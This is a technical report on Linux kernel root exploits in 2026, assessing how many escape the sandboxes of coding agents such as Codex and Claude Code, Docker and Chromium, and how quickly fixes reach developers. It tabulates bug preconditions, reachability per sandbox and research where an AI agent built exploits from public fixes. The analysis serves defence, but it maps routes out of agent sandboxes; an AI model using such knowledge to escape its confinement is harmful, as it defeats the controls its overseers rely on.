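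Hu and colleagues left out exploits that governments and criminals keep secret, because outsiders cannot study them. They argue that this matters little for judging the kernel's defences, since public exploits use the same techniques. But the omission matters a great deal for a yearly count, because attackers were already using Dirty COW when it became public, and nobody can tell how many similar flaws they are exploiting today.

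Double counting inflates the figures. Five of gVisor's 16 kernel entries for 2024 have the same description, a use-after-free in the kernel's TLS encryption code, and some may be closely related fixes. Dirty Frag has two CVE numbers but usually counts as one exploit. Hu and colleagues list more exploits than bugs because researchers sometimes attack the same bug in different ways.

For a developer, the biggest problem with these sources is that most of them cover servers. Google's test machines and bulletins concern its own server system, which has little use for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a desktop graphics card. Alsawaf's models ruled out many bugs in Bluetooth and in AMD and Intel graphics code because an attacker would need local access and the right hardware. A developer's laptop usually has that hardware, and an agent's commands run locally. But the laptop probably doesn't serve network storage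 or run encrypted virtual machines for other people. The counts are a reasonable guide to the kernel code that both kinds of machine share, but they leave out most of the laptop's drivers.

### AI, rewards and copying in 2026

Reports of kernel flaws have surged. LWN's *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports* reproduces a comment from the kernel security list, according to which the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. The rate then rose to about ten a week, and the additional reports were "AI slop". From the start of the year, the list received five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, and had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

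The number of fixes with CVE numbers also grew, from around 500 per kernel version throughout the 6.x series to more than 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and nearly 2,000 by September 2026, according to *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026). The news site Phoronix, as quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), attributes the increase to AI models that analyse the kernel's code, and adds that most of the bugs they find are minor and often in old or obscure drivers. This would explain why CVE counts rose so steeply while gVisor's list barely changed.

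AI also helped find some of the most serious bugs, including Copy Fail and GhostLock. But a person gave Theori's tool the idea that led to Copy Fail, and Anthropic's Mythos missed Bad Epoll. Although AI has made searching much easier, the best results in 2026 still often came from people who knew where to search.

Larger rewards do not explain the rise in 2026 well. gHale reports a $92,337 reward for Bad Epoll, which equals the sum of the older kernelCTF rates for the base reward, all three bonuses and the full payment for Google's server system, so the rates had apparently not changed. According to SecurityWeek (2026), Google cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth and began phasing out certain bonuses after a surge in AI-driven reports, though it expected to pay more in total. Larger rewards fit the rise in 2022 much better. Google's maximum rose from about $50,000 in 2021 to $133,337 by August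 2022, and gVisor's kernel entries rose from 2 to 15.

There is good evidence of copying. Copy Fail became public in April, and by the end of June researchers had reported Dirty Frag, Fragnesia, DirtyClone and the bridge-firewall bug, all of which let an attacker change cached file pages. These four make up nearly a third of the thirteen flaws with a working exploit. Copy Fail came from Theori, but Intruder names William Bowling of the V12 security team as Fragnesia's discoverer. The kernel project's description of the bridge bug, which Intruder reproduces, mentions the same use of `splice` to bring in a file's pages.

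AI and copying probably strengthened each other. Once a researcher has described a new kind of bug, a model can search the whole kernel for it, which no person has the patience to do. Alsawaf's experiment suggests that attackers could use AI too. If it costs 40 cents to judge whether a fix closes a serious hole, they can afford to check every fix as it comes out.

### How long do kernel bugs stay hidden?

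Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, examined 125,183 kernel bugs whose fixes name the change that introduced them. The average bug survived 2.1 years. Bugs lasted longer in some areas, averaging 4.2 years in CAN bus drivers, which are used mainly in vehicles. The longest-lived bug was a buffer overflow in network configuration code that lasted 20.7 years. A few very old bugs pull the average up. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* gives the median as 0.7 years and reports that developers found 86.5% of the bugs within five years.

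Przymus and colleagues studied 6,464 kernel CVEs in six long-term kernels and found a median of 5.4 years between the faulty change and the fix. More than 89% took over a year to fix, and only 1.4% took less than a month. Flaws rated "critical" took longer than those rated "low", so higher severity did not seem to shorten this time.

The gap between 0.7 and 5.4 years comes largely from what each study counts. Qu includes all kinds of bugs, many of which developers catch soon after introducing them. Przymus and colleagues include only flaws that reached a long-term kernel, and they count a flaw once for each kernel that contains it. An old flaw can be in all six kernels, while a recent one may be in only the newest, so old flaws count more heavily. Their measure also includes any delay in copying the fix to older kernels. The typical age of a distinct flaw is probably below 5.4 years but well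 above Qu's 0.7.

Exploitable flaws can be very old. GhostLock had been in the kernel for about 15 years when Nebula disclosed it. NFS2ROOT had been there for 12 years, Copy Fail for nine and Bad Epoll for three. A machine fully updated in 2020 already had the first three.

### Does finding more now mean fewer later?

If developers introduce flaws at a steady rate and other people find them at the same rate, then

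hidden flaws ≈ new flaws per year × average years hidden

From 2022 to 2025, gVisor's list gained about 18 kernel entries a year. If each flaw went unnoticed for about five years, around 90 were present at any one time. These are rough numbers, and they leave out flaws nobody ever finds.

Suppose better tools cut the time a flaw stays hidden from five years to one. The number of hidden flaws would fall from 90 to 18. The other 72 would surface in a burst, on top of the usual 18 a year, and then the yearly count would return to 18. The kernel would be safer after this wave of discoveries, because attackers would have fewer flaws to find on their own. But the number found each year would not fall below 18 unless developers made fewer mistakes or caught more of them before release.

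There is little sign of that yet. Przymus and colleagues found that changes that introduce flaws add 575 lines on average, while fixes add nine. In a sample of 23 large changes of this kind, nearly all were new features or rewrites, and most were competent and had been reviewed. The kernel has more than 40 million lines, and it will keep gaining flaws as long as it gains features. Fixes can also introduce flaws, such as the Unix-socket bug that Project Zero used against Chrome's sandbox.

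The same doubt came up in 2010, when the blogger nelhage listed seven well-known Linux root flaws from the previous few years, including one that developers had already fixed and then reintroduced. nelhage suspected that people were getting better at finding such bugs but saw no clear evidence that developers were introducing fewer, and the same could be said in 2026.

AI might change this if maintainers use it to check code before accepting it, since flaws caught then never reach anyone's machine. If the old flaws are running out, researchers should eventually find mostly recent ones. NFS2ROOT, which was 12 years old, suggests that many old flaws still remained in November 2026.

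## What share of those exploits work from inside a sandbox?

Probably between a quarter and three-fifths of these exploits work from inside Codex's default sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox usually leaves more bugs reachable, and a browser's leaves fewer. These are rough estimates because most researchers test a new root exploit only from an ordinary login. Hu and colleagues sorted their 121 public exploits by technique, so their collection does not show how many would work inside a sandbox. At least one of them, for CVE-2021-22555, escaped a container.

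### Thirty kernel exploits in Docker

For *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (2018), Lin, Lei and colleagues ran 88 public exploits inside Docker. In October 2017 they collected 400 Linux exploits from Exploit-DB, a public archive, taking the newest 100 in each of four categories. They removed those aimed at browsers and other desktop programs, which left 223. They then dropped 41 that failed even without a container, along with many near-duplicates, to reach the final 88.

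The tests ran each kernel exploit inside a container with Docker's default settings, on a host with a vulnerable kernel. Those settings gave the container 14 of the 38 capabilities Linux then had, most kinds of namespace but no user namespace, and a seccomp filter. AppArmor or SELinux added more rules on distributions that supported them.

Fifty of the 88 exploits (57%) still worked inside the container. That figure is weak evidence about kernel bugs, because it includes attacks on web applications and servers, which a container does not try to prevent. Of the 30 kernel exploits that gave root on ordinary Linux, only four (13%) did so in the container. Two of the four used the `waitid` bug, CVE-2017-5123, and the other two used different bugs in packet sockets. Counting the related flaws known as Stack Clash as one bug, the 30 exploits cover about 17 bugs, three of which led to an escape.

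The sample also had seven root exploits for web applications and servers, all of which failed. Capabilities, seccomp and the AppArmor or SELinux rules stopped 32 of the sample's 37 root exploits. Namespaces and resource limits stopped eight, most of which the other protections would have stopped anyway. Many of the exploits that failed still partly worked. The Stack Clash exploits, for example, take over a setuid program, but in a container that program can hold no more than the container's 14 capabilities, so the attacker becomes root only inside the container.

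Seven more kernel exploits would have worked if the container had had CAP_NET_ADMIN, which would raise the total to 11 of 30, or 37%. Lin and colleagues counted all 11 as successes because administrators often grant that capability. The higher figure matters for bubblewrap because a command in a coding agent's sandbox can often create a user namespace and hold CAP_NET_ADMIN there, whereas Docker's filter stops a process from creating one. However, at least eight of the 11 exploits need internet or packet sockets, which Codex's filter blocks.

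The test is out of date because its newest exploits are from 2017, before io_uring existed and before researchers published most of the recent firewall and packet-scheduling exploits.

### Bugs that Docker's defaults blocked

Docker publishes a list of "security non-events", kernel bugs that its default settings blocked before they were fixed. The list has 24 CVE numbers. Docker also names three bugs that the defaults did not stop, including Dirty COW. The defaults therefore failed against 3 of the 27, or 11%. This is close to the 13% that Lin and colleagues found, but the agreement means little because Docker calls the list "not even remotely complete", chose the entries from bugs it happened to notice, and has an obvious interest in reporting its successes. The newest entries are from 2016.

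By Docker's account, 16 of the 24 bugs it blocks need a capability that an ordinary user would get from a user namespace. Four are in system calls that few programs use, such as `keyctl`, which manages keys held by the kernel, and `bpf`, which loads small programs into it. Two depend on a setuid program, which Docker keeps from gaining privileges, and two need direct access to virtualisation devices, which Docker hides from the container. The two failures besides Dirty COW came from another rarely used system call, `modify_ldt`, which the filter allowed.

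Docker's filter still allows most of the kernel's system calls. In 2017 it blocked 44 of more than 300. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) counts 361 that version 29.5.2 allows unconditionally. The filter allows so many because Docker has to run nearly any server program without adjustment.

### Filters made for one program

A filter can be much tighter if its author knows which program it will confine. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin et al., 2025) describes a tool that runs a container under many settings and workloads, records the system calls and capabilities it uses, and writes a policy that allows little else. The paper compares the policies for 71 server images with a list of 45 known flaws. The stricter policies blocked the average flaw in about 86% of the images, compared with about 60% for Confine, an older tool that analyses a program's code without running it. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface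 Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (Zhan, Yu et al., 2025) reports that its own tool made about 71 CVEs unreachable from the average program.

Kang and colleagues mostly classified flaws rather than running exploits, and counted a flaw as blocked if the policy refused a call or capability that the known attack needs. Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the system call. No server in the sample needed `keyctl`, so the policies blocked its flaws in all 71 images. They blocked the flaws involving `madvise`, the memory-management call that the Dirty COW exploit uses, in only 22 to 28 images, and those in `ioctl`, which controls devices, in at most five.

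These results are of limited use for judging coding agents' sandboxes. Kang and colleagues left out images that contain only an operating system or a programming language, because people use them as a base for other software. A coding agent's sandbox is much like one of those images, since it has to run whatever the project contains.

### Android's app sandbox in 2026

The newest large test, *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026), used Android's app sandbox, which is stricter than Docker's. Android apps share the phone's Linux kernel, and Android confines each app with a seccomp filter and SELinux rules. The test gave an AI agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the public fix for a kernel bug and had it try to build an exploit that would work from an ordinary app. The agent had no access to published exploits.

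Automated screening reduced the 10,301 kernel CVEs published between January 2024 and September 2026 to 152 that looked serious and reachable on Android. The agent could trigger 38 of the 152 (25%) from inside the app sandbox, and it turned 17 of those (11% of the 152) into exploits that passed an independent test. Permission restrictions stopped more than 60% of the attempts that never triggered the bug. Another 20% or so failed because Android's kernel leaves out the relevant feature.

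The 17 include GhostLock and the ESP half of Dirty Frag, both of which also worked on real Pixel phones. Bad Epoll came close. The agent's app gained root on the development machine, but the exploit damaged the kernel so badly that the agent ran out of budget before finishing the test.

The 11% is not a share of public root exploits, because most of the 152 bugs had no public exploit and the screening had already removed many that an app could not reach. It also underestimates what a determined attacker could do, since 16 of the 21 unsuccessful exploit attempts stopped at a $1,250 spending limit. Still, dozens of recent kernel bugs were reachable from inside even this strict sandbox.

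The Dirty Frag result shows why it is risky to rely on a bug's stated preconditions. According to Domus Docs' *Linux Kernel Security Research* (2026), the ESP half needs CAP_NET_ADMIN, which an ordinary Android app does not have. The exploit worked anyway, probably because Android has a service that sets up encrypted connections for apps. Preconditions describe the routes somebody has found on one kind of system, and there may be a different route on another.

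### Twelve bugs against five sandboxes

Nobody has run a comparable set of exploits inside bubblewrap as Codex and Claude Code configure it. The table below therefore shows whether a confined process could reach each bug if the sandbox were running on a vulnerable kernel, based mainly on the preconditions for exploiting it.

The Landlock column shows Codex's fallback sandbox, which has the same network filter as the default one. The Codex column covers the default sandbox with network access off, and the next covers Claude Code's sandbox with the optional filter installed. The Docker column uses Docker's defaults from before the Copy Fail fixes. The last column shows Chromium's sandbox. Besides its list of permitted system calls, it has an empty file system and separate process and network namespaces, as a Mozilla bug report describes.

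A plain "yes" or "no" is inferred from the preconditions. "Tested" means somebody triggered the bug from that kind of sandbox. "With namespace" is also inferred, and means the process can reach the bug only if it can create its own user namespace.

| Bug | Main requirements | Landlock and network filter | Bubblewrap in Codex | Bubblewrap in Claude Code | Docker's defaults | Chromium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
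| Dirty COW (2016) | A readable file | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes, tested | Unknown |
| CVE-2017-7308 | CAP_NET_RAW, packet socket | No | No | With namespace | Yes, tested | No |
| CVE-2017-5123 | `waitid` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, tested | Yes, tested |
| CVE-2022-0185 | CAP_SYS_ADMIN | With namespace | With namespace | With namespace | No | No |
| Dirty Pipe (2022) | A readable file, `splice` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
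| CVE-2024-1086 | CAP_NET_ADMIN, firewall socket | No | No | With namespace | No | No |
| CVE-2025-38617 | CAP_NET_RAW, packet socket, control of a network interface | No | No | With namespace | Unknown | No |
| CVE-2025-38236 | Unix socket | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes, tested |
| Copy Fail (2026) | A readable file, AF_ALG socket | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dirty Frag (2026) | A readable file, network socket, and either CAP_NET_ADMIN or the RxRPC module | No | No | Yes | Unknown | No |
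| Bad Epoll (2026) | epoll | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GhostLock (2026) | Priority-inheritance locks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only five of the 60 cells come from a test, and none of those five is in a coding agent's column. Lin and colleagues ran the Docker tests, and Salls and Project Zero attacked Chrome.

Some of the exploits in the unknown cells could either work or fail. Docker names two usual routes to Dirty COW, the `ptrace` call and a special file that gives a process access to its own memory. Codex's filter blocks `ptrace`, and its Landlock policy should stop a process from opening that file for writing because it is outside the writable folders. Unless there is a third route, this would make the fallback stronger than bubblewrap against this one bug. A Chromium renderer cannot open the host's files by name, but it has some files already open or mapped into memory, so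 there may still have been files that Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe could target.

In Docker, root inside the container holds CAP_NET_RAW by default and can create the packet socket that CVE-2025-38617 needs. The known exploit also has to switch a network interface off and on, which requires CAP_NET_ADMIN. Dirty Frag depends on whether the host has the RxRPC module and whether Docker's filter allows every call the exploit makes. Claude Code's "yes" for Dirty Frag also holds only if the module is available or the command can create a user namespace.

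GhostLock is classified as not working from inside Chromium's sandbox, on the assumption that the 2014 rule against priority inheritance is still in force. That classification doesn't apply to Firefox, the browser used in Nebula's attack on Android.

### From the table to a share

The low end of each range below counts only bugs that a process could reach without creating a user namespace. The high end also counts bugs it could reach only by creating one, and treats every unknown cell as a "yes".

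| Sandbox | Reachable bugs, out of 12 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock and network filter | 5 to 7 | 42% to 58% |
| Bubblewrap in Codex | 6 to 7 | 50% to 58% |
| Bubblewrap in Claude Code | 7 to 12 | 58% to 100% |
| Docker's defaults | 8 to 10 | 67% to 83% |
| Chromium | 3 to 5 | 25% to 42% |

These shares are too high because of how the bugs were chosen. Eleven of the twelve were already described earlier in this report, and people tend to write about bugs that work almost anywhere. A random sample would contain more bugs in firewall and packet-scheduling code, which Docker and Codex both stop sandboxed programs from reaching.

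The 17 bugs that Lin and colleagues tested are a useful check because they weren't chosen for being famous. Docker let three of them through, or four if Dirty COW counts as an escape, which is 18% to 24%. Judging by the causes of failure that Lin and colleagues list, Codex's current sandbox would leave four of the 17 reachable: Dirty COW, the `waitid` bug, and one bug each in `keyctl` and `bpf`, two system calls that Codex's filter allows but Docker's blocks. If the sandboxed command could also create a user namespace, it could probably reach three or four more bugs that involve mounting a file system. That puts Codex's share at 24% to 47%.

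Docker stops a larger share of the exploits than Codex in the older sample and a smaller share in the newer one. Its filter blocks many rarely used system calls but lets a process open most kinds of socket. Codex's filter does roughly the opposite, and several of the worst bugs in 2026 happened to be in code reached through unusual kinds of socket. Copy Fail counts against Docker here, but Docker later blocked AF_ALG sockets, which would stop that exploit on most hosts.

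The two samples together suggest that between about a quarter and three-fifths of the exploits work from inside Codex's sandbox. The share is more likely to be in the lower part of that range for exploits picked at random, and in the upper part for bugs that make the news.

### Exploits that fail until somebody changes them

When a published exploit fails in a sandbox, the bug may still be reachable. Lin and colleagues counted all five of their Dirty COW exploits as blocked. In their set-up, an exploit that changed the password file changed only the container's copy, which didn't help it take over the host.

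Kang and colleagues later used a different setup, in which a Docker container had read-only access to one of the host's files, as some real containers require. A public Dirty COW exploit overwrote the file. They had replaced Docker's filter with one generated by Confine, but both filters allow the `madvise` call that the exploit uses. The filter from their own tool blocked the call and stopped the attack.

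Lin and colleagues pointed out that some of these exploits would succeed if the container could see the host's password file. A process in a bubblewrap sandbox can normally see that file. If all five Dirty COW exploits had worked, nine of the 30 exploits would have succeeded instead of four.

AI has made such changes cheap. Shehada and Qian asked their agent to move each of its 17 exploits to a newer version of the same Android kernel branch and to a neighbouring branch. All 34 attempts succeeded, at a median cost of about $12 for the newer version and $33 for the other branch. Moving an exploit between kernels is easier than moving it into a tighter sandbox, where a call the exploit needs may be missing. Even so, blocking only the steps that one public exploit takes does little to strengthen a sandbox.

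### Reachable bugs that still resist an exploit

Not every bug that can be reached from inside a sandbox allows an escape. Shehada and Qian's agent triggered 38 bugs from the app sandbox and built a verified exploit for fewer than half. For one of the others, CVE-2026-43074, it wrote a program that gained root from a debugging shell, but the same attack failed from an app because the app's memory was arranged differently. In five cases the agent concluded that the bug could not be used to gain privileges.

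Fifteen of the 17 finished exploits worked in at least 80% of trials, while the other two worked in 30% and 10%. The kernel's settings can matter as much as the sandbox. For example, Nebula estimates that stack randomisation would make nearly all GhostLock attempts fail, although any process could still reach the bug.

Bugs that already had a published exploit are a better guide to the twelve in the table. Ten of the 38 bugs were of this kind, and the agent produced its own verified exploit for seven of them. If the same proportion held in Codex's sandbox, the six or seven bugs reachable from inside it would yield four or five working escapes.

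Lin and colleagues' successful exploits should also count for less, because the researchers sometimes switched off the kernel's protections against memory attacks by hand. An exploit they recorded as working might have needed extra effort on a normally configured machine.

### Which restriction removes the most bugs?

Refusing every socket type except Unix sockets blocks five of the twelve exploits: both packet-socket bugs, CVE-2024-1086, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag. Stopping a confined process from creating a user namespace blocks four: both packet-socket bugs, CVE-2024-1086 and CVE-2022-0185. Copy Fail and one half of Dirty Frag still work without a new user namespace.

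A lead of one row is too small to show which restriction stops more exploits. Either restriction would stop two more root exploits from 2026. One uses CVE-2026-23111, a firewall bug that an attacker reaches through a user namespace, as Penligent's *CVE-2026-23111, the nf_tables Bug Behind a One-Character Root Privesc* explains. The other uses CVE-2026-64531, known as OVSwrap, for which SecPod lists the same requirement. Both also need a netlink socket, which programs use to configure the kernel's networking. Firewall and packet-scheduling bugs share this requirement, and they make up at least 24 of the 67 kernel entries in gVisor's list for 2024 to 2026. Denying user namespaces would clearly have blocked more of the bugs in Docker's older list, because many of them involved mounting file systems and needed no socket.

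Codex can refuse nearly all sockets because its commands normally have no network, whereas commands in Claude Code need internet sockets to reach its proxy. Claude Code could still refuse packet, AF_ALG and RxRPC sockets with little harm to most projects. Netlink is harder to refuse because some ordinary programs use it to list the machine's network interfaces. Both agents could also deny new user namespaces, except in projects whose tests start a browser or a container.

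Docker users can drop CAP_NET_RAW, which Docker grants to every container by default. Only one of the 71 server images that Kang and colleagues examined needed it. Dropping it would remove CVE-2017-7308 from Docker's column and resolve the unknown cell for CVE-2025-38617.

With both restrictions in place, six of the twelve bugs remain: Dirty COW, the `waitid` bug, Dirty Pipe, the Unix-socket bug, Bad Epoll and GhostLock. None of them needs a capability or an unusual type of socket.

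## How long does a kernel fix take to reach a developer's machine?

A reasonable middle estimate is that a kernel fix reaches a developer's machine about three weeks after a working exploit becomes public, but in the 2026 cases the period of exposure ranged from none to about two months. The delay matters because only a fixed kernel removes the bugs that sandboxed code can still reach.

### The stages of a fix

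A researcher who finds a kernel flaw usually reports it privately to the kernel's security team. A developer writes a patch, others review it, and a maintainer adds it to mainline, the version that later kernel releases are built from. These steps can be quick. According to the timeline in Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026), the kernel's developers received the report on Copy Fail on 23 March, were reviewing patches two days later, and added the fix to mainline on 1 April.

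Few people run mainline, though. The kernel project also maintains several older series, called stable and long-term kernels, and copies fixes into them. Where the old code differs, somebody has to adapt the patch. Distributions take a kernel series, add their own changes, and build and test a package. The developer's machine then has to install the package and restart.

Copy Fail's fix stalled partway through these stages. It had been public for four weeks when the exploit came out. In the thread that Schaumann opened that day, Sam James pointed out that no kernel series before 6.18 had the fix. Debian 13 uses an earlier series, 6.12, and so does Ubuntu 24.04, which uses 6.8 or, for newer hardware, 6.17.

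A distribution can add a fix itself if it knows the fix is urgent. The private mailing list linux-distros is meant to give distributions advance warning. Solar Designer wrote in the same thread by Schaumann that a researcher who finds a kernel flaw must first tell the kernel's security team, wait for a fix, and only then tell linux-distros. Qualys had found the list useful because distributions tested patches and prepared updates in advance. But in March 2026 Qualys announced that it would deal only with the kernel's security team from then on, because the team's policies and the list's were too different.

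Nobody warned the list about Copy Fail. When people complained, Kroah-Hartman replied that the kernel team had given this CVE a severity score, which it rarely does, and that he was confused that people had ignored it. Solar Designer then found that the team had added 168 scores, from 7.1 to 9.8, on the same Saturday in April. The reasoning attached to Copy Fail's score covered possible damage to encrypted data but not cached files, and listed the flaw as not crossing a sandbox boundary, so even distribution maintainers who read it carefully would have had no reason to hurry.

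### Why the machine has to restart

A computer loads its kernel into memory when it starts, and that copy runs until the machine shuts down. Installing a kernel package only puts a newer copy on the disk for the next start. Putting a laptop to sleep doesn't load the newer copy, because the old kernel stays in memory. A developer can therefore install every available update and still be running a kernel with a public root exploit.

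Ubuntu has enabled automatic security updates by default since version 16.04. According to Stanescu, they normally install a fix within 24 hours of its release, but the user still has to restart. Developers have good reasons to delay restarting, since it closes every editor and terminal and ends any coding agent's session. A new kernel can also cause problems with drivers from outside the distribution. Ubuntu's *USN-8277-1* (2026), a notice for Copy Fail and other flaws, warns that such drivers need recompiling, although a standard upgrade normally does this automatically.

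There seem to be no public measurements of how long Linux workstations run an old kernel after installing a new one. Figures from server fleets would be a poor substitute, because administrators often restart servers on a schedule, while developers restart their laptops when convenient. The restart times in the estimate below are therefore assumptions.

Live patching can remove the wait for a restart. The vendor compiles a corrected version of the faulty function and loads it into the running kernel, which then redirects calls from the old version to the new one. Each process switches over when it isn't in the middle of the old function. The method suits fixes that change a few lines of code, but it is much harder to use when a fix changes how the kernel arranges its data, because the data already in memory still has the old arrangement.

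The vendor also has to build a live patch for each kernel version, so developers may still have to wait for one. Canonical includes its live-patching service in Ubuntu Pro, which is free for up to five machines, but the developer has to sign up. In its posts on Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, Ubuntu tells users to restart and doesn't mention a live patch. A live patch also doesn't repair a cached file that an attacker has already altered.

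A stopgap can sometimes protect a machine sooner than a kernel fix. On the day Copy Fail became public, Ubuntu changed a small system package so that the faulty encryption module would no longer load. Automatic updates could deliver this change within a day, and the machine needed a restart only if the module was already in use. On Red Hat's systems the same code is built into the kernel, so an administrator had to block it with a boot setting, which takes effect only after a restart.

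For Dirty Frag, Ubuntu published instructions instead of an automatic block. Ubuntu explains that users had to disable the modules for both ESP and RxRPC, because an attacker could use either half of the flaw alone. Disabling ESP breaks IPsec connections, which many company VPNs use, so developers who needed such a VPN for their work could not use this protection. GhostLock had no such workaround.

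### Four timelines from 2026

The Ubuntu dates in this table are for version 25.10 and the newer of the two kernels in 24.04. ZDI-CAN-33367 is the October flaw with a public root exploit.

| | Copy Fail | Dirty Frag | GhostLock | ZDI-CAN-33367 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix public | 1 April | 5 May, for the ESP half | 21 April | No merged fix when the exploit came out |
| Exploit public | 29 April | 7 May | 8 July | By 24 October |
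| Debian 13 | 30 April | Between 7 and 23 May | By 8 July | Vulnerable in a test |
| Ubuntu | 19 May | 2 June | Unknown | Vulnerable in a test |
| Red Hat and relatives | 4 May, for RHEL 9 | Unknown | Fixes still in progress on 27 July | AlmaLinux had a fix in testing on 23 October |

Red Hat learned of Copy Fail on 22 April and rated it moderate. It sped up its work only when the exploit appeared a week later, and it had a fixed kernel for RHEL 9 five days after that. Debian had a fix one day after the exploit appeared. Linux Compatible (2026) reproduces the Debian 13 advisory, which lists Copy Fail among more than 300 CVE numbers without singling it out. Hutchings (2026), in *Debian alert DLA-4560-1 (kernel)*, announced the fix for Debian 11 two days later. More than five weeks passed between the first report and the first of these packages, and for most of that time distributions did not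 know that the flaw was urgent.

Ubuntu released its fixed kernel packages 20 days after the exploit, although it had a stopgap out on the first day. Each distribution's kernel comes in many variants, for particular clouds, small computers and real-time systems, and some get fixes later than others. *USN-8393-1 Linux kernel (Azure FIPS) vulnerabilities* (Zaiden, 2026) announced the fix for one specialised cloud variant only on 4 June. Ubuntu 26.04 was never vulnerable, because its kernel was new enough to include the fix from the start.

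Exploits were available before most of these packages. Metasploit, a widely used toolkit of ready-made exploits, had a Copy Fail module on the day of publication. On 30 April, the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) counted 91 known exploits and mentioned reports of real attacks. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May.

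Hyunwoo Kim privately reported both halves of Dirty Frag on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the kernel's public networking list, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). On 7 May, Kim sent the details and the exploit to linux-distros, with publication planned for 12 May. A third party published an exploit for one half on 7 May as well, so Kim released everything early with the distributions' agreement. At that point, the RxRPC half still had no patch.

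News reports described this as a broken embargo. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) disputed that for at least one of the circulating exploits, which SiCk had written from the public fix without seeing any of the private material. The embargo covered Kim's explanation and exploit, but the repaired code was already public, so anyone who read and understood the patch could work out the vulnerability.

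Debian's *DSA-6253-1*, which fixes both halves in Debian 13, came out at most 16 days after the exploit and probably much sooner. Debian numbers its security advisories in order, and this one falls between advisories of 30 April and 23 May. Older Debian releases also received fixes, and an advisory reproduced by Linux Compatible covers systems as old as Debian 9. Ubuntu's *USN-8371-1* (2026) came out 26 days after the exploit.

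In the thread on Fragnesia that James started, Kim wrote that the Dirty Frag fix of 5 May had accidentally made Fragnesia possible, and that the new flaw stayed in the mainline code for about nine days. Debian fixed Fragnesia on 23 May (Bonaccorso, 2026, *DSA 6295-1 linux security update*). If Kim was right, anyone who installed Debian's Dirty Frag update at once was exposed to Fragnesia until then. Someone who updates promptly can therefore remain exposed, but this isn't a good reason to delay updates, because the old kernel still had Dirty Frag.

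The fix for GhostLock came 78 days before the public exploit. Thomas Orgis, who started the discussion thread on GhostLock, found that Debian 13 and an unmodified long-term kernel from the 6.6 series were already safe on 8 July. Debian adopts whole releases of its long-term kernel, so it received the fix without anyone there having to recognise its importance. Red Hat keeps an older kernel and selects fixes for it. Its kernels were still vulnerable when the exploit appeared, and it was still working on the updates 19 days later.

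Orgis's crash of an Ubuntu system doesn't establish that Ubuntu's newest kernel was vulnerable that day. Orgis called the system current, but it ran kernel 7.0.0-14, and Ubuntu lists 7.0.0-22 as the version that fixed Dirty Frag in 26.04. The machine had probably missed at least one update, which shows how easily somebody who works with these systems for a living can end up running an old kernel.

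On 20 and 21 October, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, sent details of six Linux flaws to maintainers and public mailing lists. According to Mascellino, the one with a working root exploit was in code that the Dirty Frag fix had missed. The support company TuxCare used the exploit to get root on Debian 12 and 13, Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04, and several distributions related to Red Hat's.

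AlmaLinux had fixed kernels in testing within about three days, so a distribution doesn't always have to wait for mainline. For everyone else, installing updates and restarting every day didn't help. Sysdig thought restricting unprivileged user namespaces should block the exploit, but TuxCare had not confirmed this. TuxCare had no reports of real attacks as of 24 October.

A fix can also reach users before a flaw is widely known. According to Stanescu, Ubuntu released its first fixes for DirtyClone, another flaw in the same components, on 2 June. The flaw became widely known on 25 June, when the security company JFrog published its research. A developer who restarted during those 23 days was protected from it before the publication.

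### How a fix gives the bug away

A patch shows which lines of the kernel changed. If it adds a check, a reader can look for what went wrong without the check. Kernel developers often leave the security consequences out of the commit message, but the code still has to be public so others can review and use it.

A message on a public kernel list gave a clue to the Copy Fail flaw 33 days before the exploit came out. Roovers (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, quotes James's observation that the message, sent on 27 March, mentioned "page-cache exposure". No public exploit is known from that period. Each kernel version includes thousands of changes, and apparently no outsider noticed this one, or anyone who did kept quiet.

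A month later, people knew what to look for. Brad Spengler, who develops the hardened kernel grsecurity, publicly said that the Dirty Frag fix addressed a bug of the same class as Copy Fail. SiCk read the patch, saw how to exploit the flaw, and published a working exploit two days after the date on the fix. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, James (2026) replied that this shows "a lot about how folks are quickly going from fixes" to exploits.

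SiCk's message doesn't mention an AI model, so the case shows only what a skilled person can do in two days. But models reduce the need for such a person. Shehada and Qian's agent turned public fixes into working exploits, and Alsawaf's models cheaply identified the flaws worth an attacker's time.

A public fix can also help a model find a different bug. *CVE 2026 31504* records a packet-socket flaw found in an audit with Claude Code that was based on CVE-2025-38617, the 20-year-old race described earlier. The fix for that race had left a similar mistake in a neighbouring function. This audit helped defenders, but an attacker could run the same search and keep the result secret.

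For planning, two days is a better assumption than the 28 days that Copy Fail's public fix went without a public exploit, at least for fixes that resemble a recent famous bug. These cases don't measure how much AI has shortened the average time from fix to exploit, which would require comparable attempts on the same fixes with and without a model.

### Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora and Arch

Developers on Debian 13 had the shortest known waits in these cases. Ubuntu released kernel packages more slowly in the spring, but it installs them automatically and released its first stopgap quickly. A Debian user who doesn't install updates for two weeks loses most of the advantage over Ubuntu.

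Fedora and Arch move their users to new upstream kernels throughout the year. A Fedora or Arch machine running 6.19.12 or later on 29 April already had the Copy Fail fix, while Debian 13 did not. Arch usually packages a new kernel within days, whereas Fedora first puts it through a testing stage. On Arch, the update normally removes the old kernel's modules from the disk, so a newly connected device may not work until the machine restarts, which gives people a reason to restart.

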